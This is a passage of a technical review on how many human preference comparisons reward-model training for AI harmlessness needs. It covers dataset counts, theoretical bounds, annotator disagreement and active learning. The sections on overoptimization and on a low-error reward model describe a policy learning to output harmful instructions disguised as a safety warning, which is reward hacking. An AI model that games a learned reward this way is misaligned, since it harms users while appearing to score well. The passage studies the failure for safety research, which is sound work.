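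A published count can understate the number of human comparisons when several people judge each pair. If three people judge each of 10,000 pairs, they make 30,000 comparisons, but a dataset that keeps only the majority vote has 10,000 entries. Extra judges raise the cost and make each result more reliable, but they do not broaden the dataset's coverage, which depends on the number and variety of prompts and pairs.

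Comparisons also differ in how much a person has to read or watch. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time. They found that longer clips taught the reward model more per comparison but less per frame. In text datasets, Meta's prompts and responses averaged 799 tokens, or word fragments, compared with 153 in Anthropic's harmlessness data, so a Meta annotator had about five times as much to read.

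Published totals can also include data that wasn't used for training. *Llama 2* lists the OpenAI summary dataset at 176,625 comparisons, while Stiennon and colleagues give 64,832. Their release also contained comparisons used for evaluation, which may explain the difference. Totals may also leave out many judgments that a developer paid for but never used. Lambert expects buyers to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones, because the instructions are still changing at first.

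Some "preference data" contains no paid human judgments. Meta's full training pool for *Llama 2* held about 2.9 million comparisons, roughly half of them from public datasets. More than a million of those came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and another 33,000 were synthetic. The 2.9 million total is therefore not a count of human safety judgments.

A dataset's name and size don't show how many human judgments about harm went into a model, because AI may have influenced or replaced some of the labels. In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators saw GPT-4's recommended label and reasoning before giving their own, and GPT-4 also made the first quality check on each batch, so these human judgments are not independent of GPT-4. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) took 10,000 examples from *BeaverTails* and, for some experiments, replaced the human preferences with those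 of trained reward models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), the only human comparisons Anthropic researchers used to train their starting models were about helpfulness.

### What developers disclose now

The most detailed public counts for leading chat models are now several years old. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documents for six model families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. One of its ten questions was how much human preference data the developers had collected. Chalkidis found that the developers mostly explained the form of the annotation, such as comparing two responses, but said little about who the annotators were or how the prompts were chosen and the data filtered. He also found that in recent work the developers did not disclose how they collected human feedback.

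There is no public count for GPT-5 or Claude 4 to compare with the 44,000 harm comparisons of 2022. That older number comes from a research project, which Chalkidis treats as the main source on the first Claude only because Anthropic published no other documentation for that model. His survey ends with GPT-5, released in August 2025.

As of 2026, according to Lambert, there was still no open model released with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. The largest recent human datasets released for models were NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. The balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models was unknown. Many new teams use AI feedback or an existing reward model instead of collecting human comparisons.

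Developers can collect feedback from users instead of annotators. Chat applications sometimes show users two responses and ask which they prefer, or offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert notes that developers may use this feedback for training or only for evaluation, depending on the application. A developer with millions of users could collect a huge number of comparisons this way, but few would be about harm, and someone who asks for dangerous instructions is a poor judge of which response is safer.

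Public datasets let outsiders check whether more data helps. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) trained reward models on four of them, including Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF had the largest average gain each time the training data doubled, between 2.4% and 4.7% depending on the model. On RewardBench, a standard set of tests for reward models, more data often did not help and sometimes hurt. PKU-SafeRLHF gave the best safety results at every sample size, and 10,000 of its examples outperformed 140,000 of Anthropic's.

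According to the same study, the best reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard used from 10,000 to more than 700,000 preference pairs, some written and ranked entirely by AI. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone releasing a preference dataset report how much better training on the full set works than training on a random 10–25% of it. A developer can run the same check privately before ordering more comparisons. If accuracy on harm stops improving after a quarter of the data, another batch of the same kind is unlikely to help much.

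## Why the formulas and the datasets give different numbers

In 2022, Anthropic made a model much less harmful with the help of 44,000 comparisons about harm. For a reward model with 4,096 features, the corrected bound of Zhu and colleagues gives 37 million comparisons, about 840 times as many. The table compares the sizes of datasets with the calculated numbers. The calculations use ε = 0.1 and set unknown constants to 1. They also set the score limit LB and the coverage coefficient to 1 unless a row gives another value.

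| Comparisons | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| 44,000 | Anthropic's red-teaming data |
| 83,400 or 166,800 | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| 410,000 | Lower bound, 4,096 features |
| 450,000 | Upper bound, 50 features |
| 1.4 million | Meta's data for *Llama 2*, including helpfulness |
| 37 million | Upper bound, 4,096 features |
| 3.7 billion | Upper bound, 4,096 features, coverage coefficient of 10 |
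| 200 trillion | Upper bound, 4,096 features, score limit of 5 |

With 4,096 features, the upper bound varies by a factor of more than five million depending on the other assumptions. The score limit has the largest effect.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate how good a policy a dataset guarantees. With 4,096 features, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would guarantee a policy that scores within about 0.51 of the best one. For Anthropic's 44,000 the formula gives 2.9, which guarantees nothing, because scores between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2. Training on those comparisons still worked. Real problems may be easier than the worst case, and the trained model may also have been further from the best one than anyone could tell; there is evidence for both explanations.

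### How many features matter

The bound counts every number in the language model's last internal layer as a feature. After pretraining, a few features may capture most of what people care about, and the rest would then raise the count without adding much information.

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) derives the bound for a score that depends on only k of the d features. The squared error is then proportional to k ln(d/k)/n instead of d/n. Nobody has to know in advance which k features matter, and the logarithm accounts for having to find them. If 50 of 4,096 features matter, k ln(d/k) is about 220, so the number of comparisons needed for a given error falls by a factor of about 19.

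They then looked for such sparsity in human data. They froze Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model with 2,048 features in its last layer, and trained only the final scoring layer on samples from a set of 76,300 human comparisons. A penalty on the weights pushed the less useful ones to zero. With 800 comparisons, 92 features (about 4.5%) kept a nonzero weight, and with 3,200 comparisons, 154 did (about 7.5%). Test accuracy was at least 3% higher than without the penalty. According to the formula, having only 92 useful features would cut the number of comparisons needed about sevenfold, and having 154 would cut it about fivefold.

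Neither figure measures the true k. The researchers weakened the penalty as the data grew, which keeps more features in the model, and the share of features kept was still rising at the largest size they report. When they trained the whole network instead, as developers usually do, the penalty improved accuracy by only 0.9%.

The best method in theory has to try every possible set of k features, which takes far too much computation. The penalty is a practical substitute, but it achieves nearly the same rate only if the relevant features are not too strongly correlated with the others. Without that condition, the proved bound shrinks so slowly that halving the typical error takes 16 times as many comparisons, instead of four times as many. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) adds that methods such as DPO may not get this reduction in comparisons, because they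 fit a policy, which is more complex than a score.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, estimated the number of features another way. For each of seven preference datasets, including Anthropic's and PKU-SafeRLHF, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes how two responses differ, using a few features from a fixed list. The list had 32 features, such as "refuses user's request", and about four applied to a typical pair. The autoencoder learned from the responses alone, so finding the features took no human judgments.

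In predicting people's choices, a simple logistic regression on these features achieved 67% of a 3-billion-parameter reward model's improvement over chance. If 32 features were all that mattered, the corrected bound would fall from 37 million to about 290,000. But the regression misses a third of the reward model's improvement, and that third could include much of what matters for severe harm. The rarest feature that Movva and colleagues list as an example occurs in 4% of a dataset's pairs. A feature that occurs in one pair in 10,000 would barely change the average accuracy, so this method has little chance of finding it.

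### Why typical data may do better than the bound

The bound assumes that every comparison is as uninformative as the score limit allows. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in one comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that people pick the better response. This is 0.197 at a score difference of 1 and 0.000045 at a difference of 10, the maximum for LB = 5. If all pairs in *BeaverTails* were equally hard, the annotators' 60.9% agreement would imply a difference of about 1. A comparison at that difference is more than 4,000 times as informative as one at the maximum, and the bound grows with the square of that ratio.

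The saving is smaller if close pairs and lopsided pairs differ on separate features. Suppose a feature for bomb-making instructions varies only in pairs where nearly everyone picks the refusal. Comparing two polite refusals doesn't help measure that feature's weight. But the developer may not need the weight precisely. The refusal ranks first whether it is ahead by 6 points or 8, so a few comparisons may be enough to get the order right.

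Keeping the policy close to its starting model should also reduce the number of comparisons needed, but it doesn't explain the gap in the table. At typical penalty weights, the saving that Zhao and colleagues proved applies only when the target ε is much smaller than 0.1.

The constants in these proofs are another source of inaccuracy, although they raise the published bounds rather than lower them. The calculations above set the unknown constant to 1, but the constant Yao and colleagues give is roughly 50 times larger for score differences of at most 1. With their constant, a typical error of 0.1 takes about 51 million comparisons even if only 154 of 2,048 features matter, whereas their experiments showed a benefit from 800 comparisons.

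Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, consider most classical bounds of this type too loose to be practical for deep neural networks. Their alternative theory accounts for how the compared responses are related. If responses branch from shared openings, a comparison between two of them also gives information about others with the same opening. In their analysis, this structure reduces the reward model's uncertainty by a factor of up to log n / log log n, or about 4.5 for n = 44,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. Models trained with comparisons of such branching responses won 65% of contests against the baselines on average across three language tasks.

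### Why practice may need more

All these calculations assume that a single Bradley-Terry score explains people's choices, but the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied contradict one another on refusals. In Anthropic's data, responses that go along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing have a win rate 14 percentage points lower. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, responses that refuse have a win rate 31 points lower.

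Suppose a developer mixes equal amounts of data from two such groups, and 80% of one group picks the refusal but only 20% of the other does. The fitted score difference is zero, which predicts an even split and is wrong for both groups. A million more comparisons would only make that estimate of zero more precise. Correcting existing labels can help more than collecting new ones. When the researchers relabelled the LMArena examples that rewarded harmful answers, the resulting model's safety score rose by 37%, with no loss in overall performance.

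The bounds also depend on a coverage coefficient that the developer can't calculate in advance, because it depends on which responses the policy produces as it trains. Benchmark accuracy can't replace the coefficient, because benchmarks usually test reward models on existing responses rather than the policy's own, as Razin, Wang and colleagues point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025).

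Even on the right kind of responses, accuracy is an average, so a reward model that is right on 95% of pairs could be wrong on every pair about one rare poison. If those pairs make up one in 10,000, correcting all of them would raise accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, far less than the random variation in most test sets.

### Low error with a bad policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a reward model with low average error can still produce a bad policy. A small example shows how. Suppose the starting model gives one of three responses to a dangerous request:

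| Response | How often the starting model gives it | True score | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | About 50% | 1 | 1 |
| A vague answer | About 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Full instructions, worded as a safety warning | Once in a million | −5 | 2 |

The reward model is wrong by 7 points about one response, so its average error over the starting model's output is 0.000007. It orders 99.9998% of random pairs correctly. If the developer drew 44,000 pairs at random from these responses, there would be a 92% chance that none included the dangerous one.

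A policy that always picks the highest-scoring response gives the instructions every time, and its true score is 6 points lower than the refusal's. If the starting model gave them once in a billion responses, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the policy would be just as bad. A low enough average error rules this out, but how low it must be depends on how rare the response is. Here it would have to be below about 0.000006 for us to be sure that the refusal still scored highest.

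The usual penalty for differing from the starting model helps if it is strong enough. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best penalized policy gives the instructions about 4% of the time, which is still about 40,000 times as often as the starting model does. With a weight of 0.05, the best policy gives them 99.9% of the time.

Random comparisons fail here because they almost never include the response that matters. In the four-response example from Zhu and colleagues, random comparisons do include the bad responses but hardly test what makes those responses bad.

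Conversely, Razin and colleagues found that a reward model that orders every pair correctly can still work poorly for training a policy. Training is slow when the reward model gives very similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. They proved that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one, and experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this. The same reward model can also separate one language model's responses well and another's poorly. So extra comparisons that raise accuracy don't always improve the policy.

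### Early experiments on the amount of data

The best-known early measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of tests they wanted to run, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs instead, without any noise. The researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs, optimized responses against each smaller model, and checked the results with the gold model.

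With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the true, or "gold", score and reduced overoptimization, in which the learned score keeps rising while the gold score falls. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons brought no improvement.

They described overoptimization with a formula. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score, the gain in true score is

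gain = s(α − βs), where s = √KL

KL is the divergence from the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants. The gain peaks at s = α/(2β) and then declines. The researchers fitted the formula on up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model but less regularly with the amount of data, so the study gave no formula for how many comparisons a developer needs. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked like stopping the training early and did not raise the true score at any given distance from the starting model.

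In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models with between 9 billion and 200 billion parameters and tested them mostly on reasoning. When they trained the policy on more than 200,000 prompts, the learned reward rose steadily, but performance on most reasoning tasks improved quickly at first and then levelled off. Extra prompts need no human judgments, but because the gains level off, a developer can't make up for a shortage of comparisons by adding prompts.

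More data for the reward model itself kept helping. Hou and colleagues tested this on 11,000 mathematics questions, varying the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. For the same amount of data, adding questions always worked better than adding solutions per question. This may not carry over to harmlessness, because a mathematics solution is either right or wrong. But it agrees with the theory that coverage matters as well as quantity.

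### Recent work on scaling

Two studies from 2025 give reasons not to collect data indiscriminately. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that reward models trained on nearly every popular public preference dataset, first individually and then combined, all did worse than one trained on the researchers' own curated data. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that raising the share of newly collected prompts in the policy's training from 10% to 20% and then 50% made the policy noticeably worse, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of good prompts.

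The most detailed measurement of how the number of comparisons affects a reward model is in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026). They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them up, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these, adding all of a prompt's comparisons together. Each trained model chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored the choices.

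The highest true score that each reward model reached grew in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise from the Bradley-Terry formula that reversed a third of the labels.

On such a curve, about 10,000 comparisons are enough for half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000. Another gain the size of that half, beyond 300,000, would take about 15 million comparisons in total.

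The curve follows from a simple model of the task. Aouad and colleagues treat the true scores of all possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They proved that no policy can raise the average score by more than

σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. More comparisons help by giving the policy a larger pool of judged responses to choose from, and the best of a pool improves slowly as the pool grows. With p = 0.01 and no limit on K, this ceiling is 3.7σ for 44,000 comparisons and 4.5σ for Meta's 1.4 million. Thirty-two times as much data raises it by 23%.

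This is consistent with the bounds in which error shrinks as 1/√n. Those bounds measure the distance to a fixed best policy and assume that responses share features, so each comparison gives information about many responses. Aouad and colleagues measure the total gain over the starting model, and in their theory a comparison gives information only about the responses compared.

Their result also suggests letting the policy move until K is near ln(pM). Doubling the data then raises K by only 0.7. But the rule is meant to produce a high average score, and a policy that follows it could still give some harmful responses. With M = 44,000 and p = 0.01, K is about 6.1, which is enough for a policy to give the disguised instructions in the earlier example 46% of the time.

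The 2022 and 2026 experiments that measured true scores against the number of comparisons both used a reward model as the judge, so they show how well one model can learn another model's scores. People's judgments may not follow a single score. Neither study measured harmlessness separately, either.

### What a bound can tell a planner

A bound is more useful for scaling up from a pilot than for setting the total from scratch, because the unknown constants cancel out. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 10,000 comparisons and estimates its typical error from pairs that many people have judged. If the error is 0.3 and the target is 0.1, the 1/ε² rule gives nine times as many comparisons, or 90,000. This assumes that the prompts, responses and annotators' guidelines stay the same.

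Before buying all 90,000 comparisons, the developer can test the rule with 20,000, which should reduce the error from 0.3 to about 0.21. If the error stays near 0.3, the quantity of data is probably not the main problem. The annotators may disagree in ways that no single score can fit, or the scoring model may be unable to represent what they care about.

The constants also cancel out for coverage. If a danger appears in only one pair in 100, the number of comparisons needed rises a hundredfold, whether the total is a thousand or a million. A developer can therefore decide to collect pairs that contain the danger without knowing the constant in any theorem.

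## Allowing for disagreement about harm

When two annotators give the same pair different labels, one of them may have misread it, the guidelines may be ambiguous, or the two may have different values. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out that these causes need different remedies. Annotator training and quality control reduce mistakes, and clearer wording reduces ambiguity. If values differ, someone has to decide whose view the model should follow.

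Suppose 70% of annotators consider response A safer than response B, the other 30% think the opposite, and everyone clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. A then gets 66% of the votes. Collecting more votes would measure that share more precisely. Removing every mistake would raise it only to 70%, because the other 30% of annotators would still consider B safer. By the single-pair formula, that increase would cut the number of judgments needed for 95% confidence in the majority from 59 to 38.

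Ambiguity in a rule can be hard to separate from differences in values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a ban on "offensive language", which doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote a slur. Someone can add a rule about quotation, but the people choosing that rule may find that their values differ.

One method searches a developer's existing labels for the causes of disagreement. It marks which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, then fits a simple rule for each annotator that predicts an "unsafe" label from those concepts. The rules predicted AI annotators' labels with more than 80% accuracy. Comparing the rules shows where annotators disagree, but a developer still has to work out why.

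### What agreement rates imply for the count

If the preference gap is Δ, two annotators agree with probability a = 1/2 + 2Δ². The single-pair formula then becomes

n = ln(1/δ) / (a − 1/2)

The number of comparisons needed therefore depends on how far agreement exceeds 50%. The table lists the counts from earlier sections alongside those for other agreement rates, all at 95% confidence.

| Task | Agreement | Judgments per pair |
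|---|---|---|
| Safe-or-unsafe labels, *BeaverTails* | 81.7% | 10 |
| Helpfulness comparisons, Dai and colleagues | 69.0% | 16 |
| Harmlessness comparisons, Dai and colleagues | 66.5% | 19 |
| Harmlessness comparisons, *BeaverTails* | 60.9% | 28 |
| Hypothetical task | 55% | 60 |
| Hypothetical task | 51% | 300 |

The counts again assume that all pairs are equally hard to judge. But agreement of 60.9% could also mean that everyone agrees on 22% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Each clear pair would then need only one judgment, and no number of judgments would settle the rest.

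*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats error rates between 5% and 38% as realistic for human annotation. The formula gives 8 judgments per pair at a 5% error rate and about 104 at 38%.

### Many pairs once, or fewer pairs several times

A developer training a reward model doesn't have to resolve disagreement about every pair, because the model combines evidence across pairs. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) describes two ways to use 12,000 annotations. A developer can label 12,000 examples once each, or label 4,000 examples three times each and keep the majority label.

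Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time. The majority of three is then right 78.4% of the time, so the labels are better but there are only a third as many. In the single-pair formula, the strength of the evidence from n labels is proportional to nΔ²:

- 12,000 single labels: 12,000 × 0.2² = 480
- 4,000 majority labels: 4,000 × 0.284² ≈ 323

Given the same number of labels, labeling each pair once covers three times as many pairs as labeling each pair three times and keeping the majority vote. It also gives about 1.5 times as much evidence about a pattern that runs through all the pairs. Training on all three votes instead of the majority would recover the lost evidence, but it would still cover only a third as many pairs.

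Repeated judging looks better when new pairs take a lot of work to produce. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, had to hold a conversation with a model to create each comparison. With the numbers above, three votes per pair become the better choice once preparing a pair takes more work than about one judgment.

Repeated judging also shows which pairs people disagree about, but it takes many judgments per pair. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated that if between 30% and 70% of people prefer one response, it takes 81 to 97 judgments of a pair to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. They considered this too expensive for a whole dataset, so they trained an initial reward model and discarded the pairs whose two responses it scored similarly.

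GPT-4 judged that reward models trained on the remaining pairs led to better policies, despite the smaller dataset. The filter is a sensible way to remove pairs whose labels are mostly noise, but it would also discard pairs whose score difference is small because two groups hold firm and opposite views.

Studies of how to *test* models disagree on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each ranked systems more consistently than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for the same total number of ratings, collecting up to 100 per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible.

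The choice of metric probably explains part of this conflict. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), a test based on average error needed 1,000 ratings, with 40 to 100 per item, so it covered 10 to 25 items. A test based on precision, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, needed 50,000 ratings. Ten to 25 items might be enough to detect a difference between two models on one metric, but they couldn't represent the range of harmful requests.

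### Who disagrees about safety

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google dataset in which 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations. In these conversations, users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. After 19 raters were removed for low-quality work, each conversation had 104 ratings. Just over 60% of these ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

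Safety experts at the company disagreed with the majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority's was "safe", and in 4% the labels were reversed. Adding more raters would hardly have changed these figures. If a population is split 60–40 on a conversation, the majority view among 104 randomly chosen members matches the population's about 98% of the time.

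The experts also define the rating guidelines, so they may have applied the guidelines differently than the crowd did. Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design will take more work.

Latine raters agreed with each other most by one measure and white raters by two others, so it's unclear which ethnic group agrees most within itself. The groups had only 13 to 25 members each. On a single conversation, the difference between two groups of 22 has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, so patterns across many conversations are more reliable than a split on one.

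Demographic groups are also only a rough guide to values. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters' moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than demographics do. But measuring every rater's values is expensive, so developers may still recruit by country, age or ethnicity.

PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Kirk and colleagues, has 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people. Only one person judged each prompt, so the dataset can't be used to check whether two people would disagree about the same responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a larger dataset collected at Meta that partly fixes this. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least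 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

The researchers also surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries about their preferences among responses written to express different values. These preferences varied widely within every country. The English responses of 21 language models covered a much narrower range and matched only 41% of people's preferences. The prompts concerned everyday uses such as travel advice, so the survey doesn't measure disagreement about harm.

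The narrow range matters for data collection because people can choose only among the responses they see. In one example, a user says they are struggling with a loss. Some people prefer a reply that draws on faith, and others prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, no number of comparisons will reveal this difference. When models wrote four responses independently, only 15% of the sets contained one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

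Zhang and colleagues then tested whether training could teach a model one set of values, using GPT-4o in place of human annotators. The fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time when the training comparisons used independently written responses, but about 70–90% of the time when the responses were deliberately varied. A developer who wants to learn how groups differ on harm should therefore check that the paired responses differ on the disputed point before buying more judgments.

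### When each group needs its own answer

If 75% of annotators pick the safer response, 24 judgments are enough to identify the majority view with 95% confidence. The plan for DICES had 12 demographic groups, with three age groups in each of four ethnic groups. If each group splits 75–25, finding the majority view in all 12 with a 5% chance of any error takes 44 judgments per group. The total is 528 judgments, 22 times as many as for a single overall majority.

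The developer also has to recruit each group deliberately. If a group makes up 1% of the annotator pool, a developer recruiting at random would need about 4,400 people to get 44 votes from that group.

Training a separate reward model for each group multiplies the number of comparisons needed by the number of groups, but the increase can be much smaller if the groups mostly agree. The bound for a linear score grows with the number of features. If ten groups share a score with 4,096 features and each differs only on 50 known features, the total is 4,096 + 10 × 50 = 4,596 features, 12% more than a single score has.

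*PLURAL* (2026), a preference dataset covering several countries, has about 18,000 entries each for India and Brazil. A dataset with that many entries for each of 195 countries would have about 3.5 million, two and a half times Meta's total for *Llama 2*, and would still treat each country as a single group.

When groups disagree about harm, a developer has to choose whose judgments the model should follow, such as those of the overall majority or the most cautious group. Estimating each group's judgments separately doesn't settle this choice, even with unlimited data. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgments about harm, preserves the disagreement instead of averaging it, so developers can at least see the choice they face.

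### The estimate of 10 to 100 million samples

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that no RLHF system can represent diverse values, remain practical to train and resist manipulation at once. According to their abstract, developers collect 1,000 to 10,000 samples, while "true global representation" requires 10 million to 100 million.

The first range is far below Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons and Meta's 1.4 million. The paper also uses one symbol for both the number of preference pairs and the number of annotators, which are very different quantities.

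The paper does not derive the second range, and its own definition of representativeness leads to a much smaller number. A policy counts as representative if the estimate of its average value to the population is within ε of the truth. If each person's value lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of randomly chosen people needed for 95% confidence:

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

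This holds whether the population is a million or eight billion. It covers one finished policy and assumes that each person can report that policy's value accurately, which is harder than choosing between two responses. Drawing people at random from the whole world would also be difficult, and using ten million annotators from a few rich countries would not solve that problem.

Requiring 10 million comparisons would make sense if about 540 groups each needed a separate estimate to within 0.01, and 100 million would correspond to about 5,400 groups. With a tolerance of 0.05, both totals would be 25 times smaller. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't set thresholds for how much representation is sufficient, and without them there is no basis for a particular number.

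Their main theorem gives a number of computing operations, not human judgments, for a system that must be both representative and robust. That number grows exponentially with the "dimensionality" of the context.

### Does slight inconsistency multiply the count by eight?

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, May 2026), a doctoral thesis, reports a simulation in which 1,847 comparisons were enough when choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. When the choices departed slightly from the model, the number rose to 15,329. Both figures are for ranking 100 items in a single list, not for 100 prompts or annotators.

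The size of the departure, γ, is the largest gap on any pair between the true chance of preferring one item and the chance predicted by the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. In the simulation γ was 0.01, so the best-fitting model was off by at most one percentage point on any pair. According to the thesis, as soon as γ is above zero, the number of comparisons needed jumps from about n log n / s² to about n²/γ², where s is the smallest score difference between two items.

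Guo then uses annotator disagreement to estimate that γ is between 0.06 and 0.14 in real data, but disagreement doesn't measure γ. Suppose 65% of people prefer A to B. A score difference of 0.62 predicts this, so γ can be zero even though 35% of people disagree with the majority. Now suppose everyone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Nobody disagrees, but no set of scores fits this cycle. The model's best option is to predict 50% for every pair, which makes γ 0.5.

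Strangely, the formula also gives a lower count when the fit is worse (a larger γ), because γ² is in the denominator. Scaling the simulated 15,329 comparisons from γ = 0.01 to γ = 0.08 gives about 240, far fewer than the 1,847 for a perfect fit.

At the other extreme, the formula gives an enormous count when γ is one in a million. But a departure that small would have at most a 0.2% chance of changing any of 1,847 results, so a method that worked before would almost always still work. The thesis acknowledges that for a list of limited length, the change comes at a threshold of about s/n instead of at zero.

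Measuring γ properly requires collecting repeated votes on the same pairs and comparing the observed shares with the model's predictions. Estimating one share to within 8 percentage points takes about 150 votes, and to within 1 point about 9,600. A large misfit is worrying because no amount of data will make a single score fit those choices. But a low agreement rate does not justify collecting eight times as many harmlessness comparisons.

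### Getting many people to agree on many objectives

Lower bounds from a different field, communication complexity, concern the cost of reaching agreement. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) considers N agents, some human and some AI, who exchange messages about M objectives, such as harmlessness and privacy. They finish when any two of them are likely to have estimates within ε of each other on every objective. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least as fast as

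M N² log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. With one objective, 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 6.6 million bits, leaving out the constant.

Annotators in RLHF send their judgments to a developer, who combines them, so they never have to learn one another's views or agree. The 6.6 million bits should therefore not be read as 6.6 million comparisons, even though a comparison carries at most one bit and Nayebi lists pairwise preferences among the possible messages.

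The N² term is also questionable. The proof in an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), adds up the communication for every pair of agents, as if each pair had to communicate separately. In that version's example, the agents could instead send their numbers to one agent, who would send back the total. This would take about N log(N/ε) bits, or 16,600 for the same 1,000 agents.

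The growth with M is easier to apply to annotation. If a developer wants independent judgments on 19 categories of harm, each response pair needs up to 19 answers instead of one. Nayebi recommends that people first agree on a small list of values for AI systems to follow.

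## Choosing which comparisons to buy

A reward model learns little from a comparison whose result it could already predict. In active learning, the developer uses what the model has learned so far to choose which pairs people judge next, and may therefore need fewer judgments.

### Why some pairs teach more than others

For a score that depends on one feature, a formula in the survey by Liu and colleagues gives the information in a comparison as

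p(1 − p) × (difference in the feature)²

where p is again the chance that people pick the better response. Suppose the feature is the amount of detail in bomb-making instructions, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a complete recipe. Its weight is −6.9, so about 999 people in 1,000 prefer the refusal to the recipe. The table compares that pair with a refusal and a vague answer that has a value of 0.3.

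| Pair | Feature difference | p(1 − p) | Information | Judgments to measure the weight with a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and complete recipe | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | about 1,000 |
| Refusal and vague answer | 0.3 | 0.0995 | 0.0090 | about 110 |

Each judgment of the second pair gives as much information as about nine of the first, because nearly everyone rejects the recipe. An even split isn't ideal either, because two refusals with no detail would produce one and give no information about this weight. The most informative response to compare with the refusal would have a value of about 0.35, and 92% of people would still pick the refusal.

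The formula depends on the true weight, which the developer is trying to estimate. Active learning therefore usually works in rounds, and the developer chooses each round's pairs using the latest estimate.

Developers can also choose who judges each pair. One model in the survey assigns each annotator a reliability that multiplies the score difference. For a difference of 0.5, a judgment from someone with a reliability of 2 carries about 3.3 times as much information as one from someone with a reliability of 1. But an annotator whose values differ from the majority's would look unreliable in this model, so choosing annotators by reliability could exclude minority views.

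### Covering every feature

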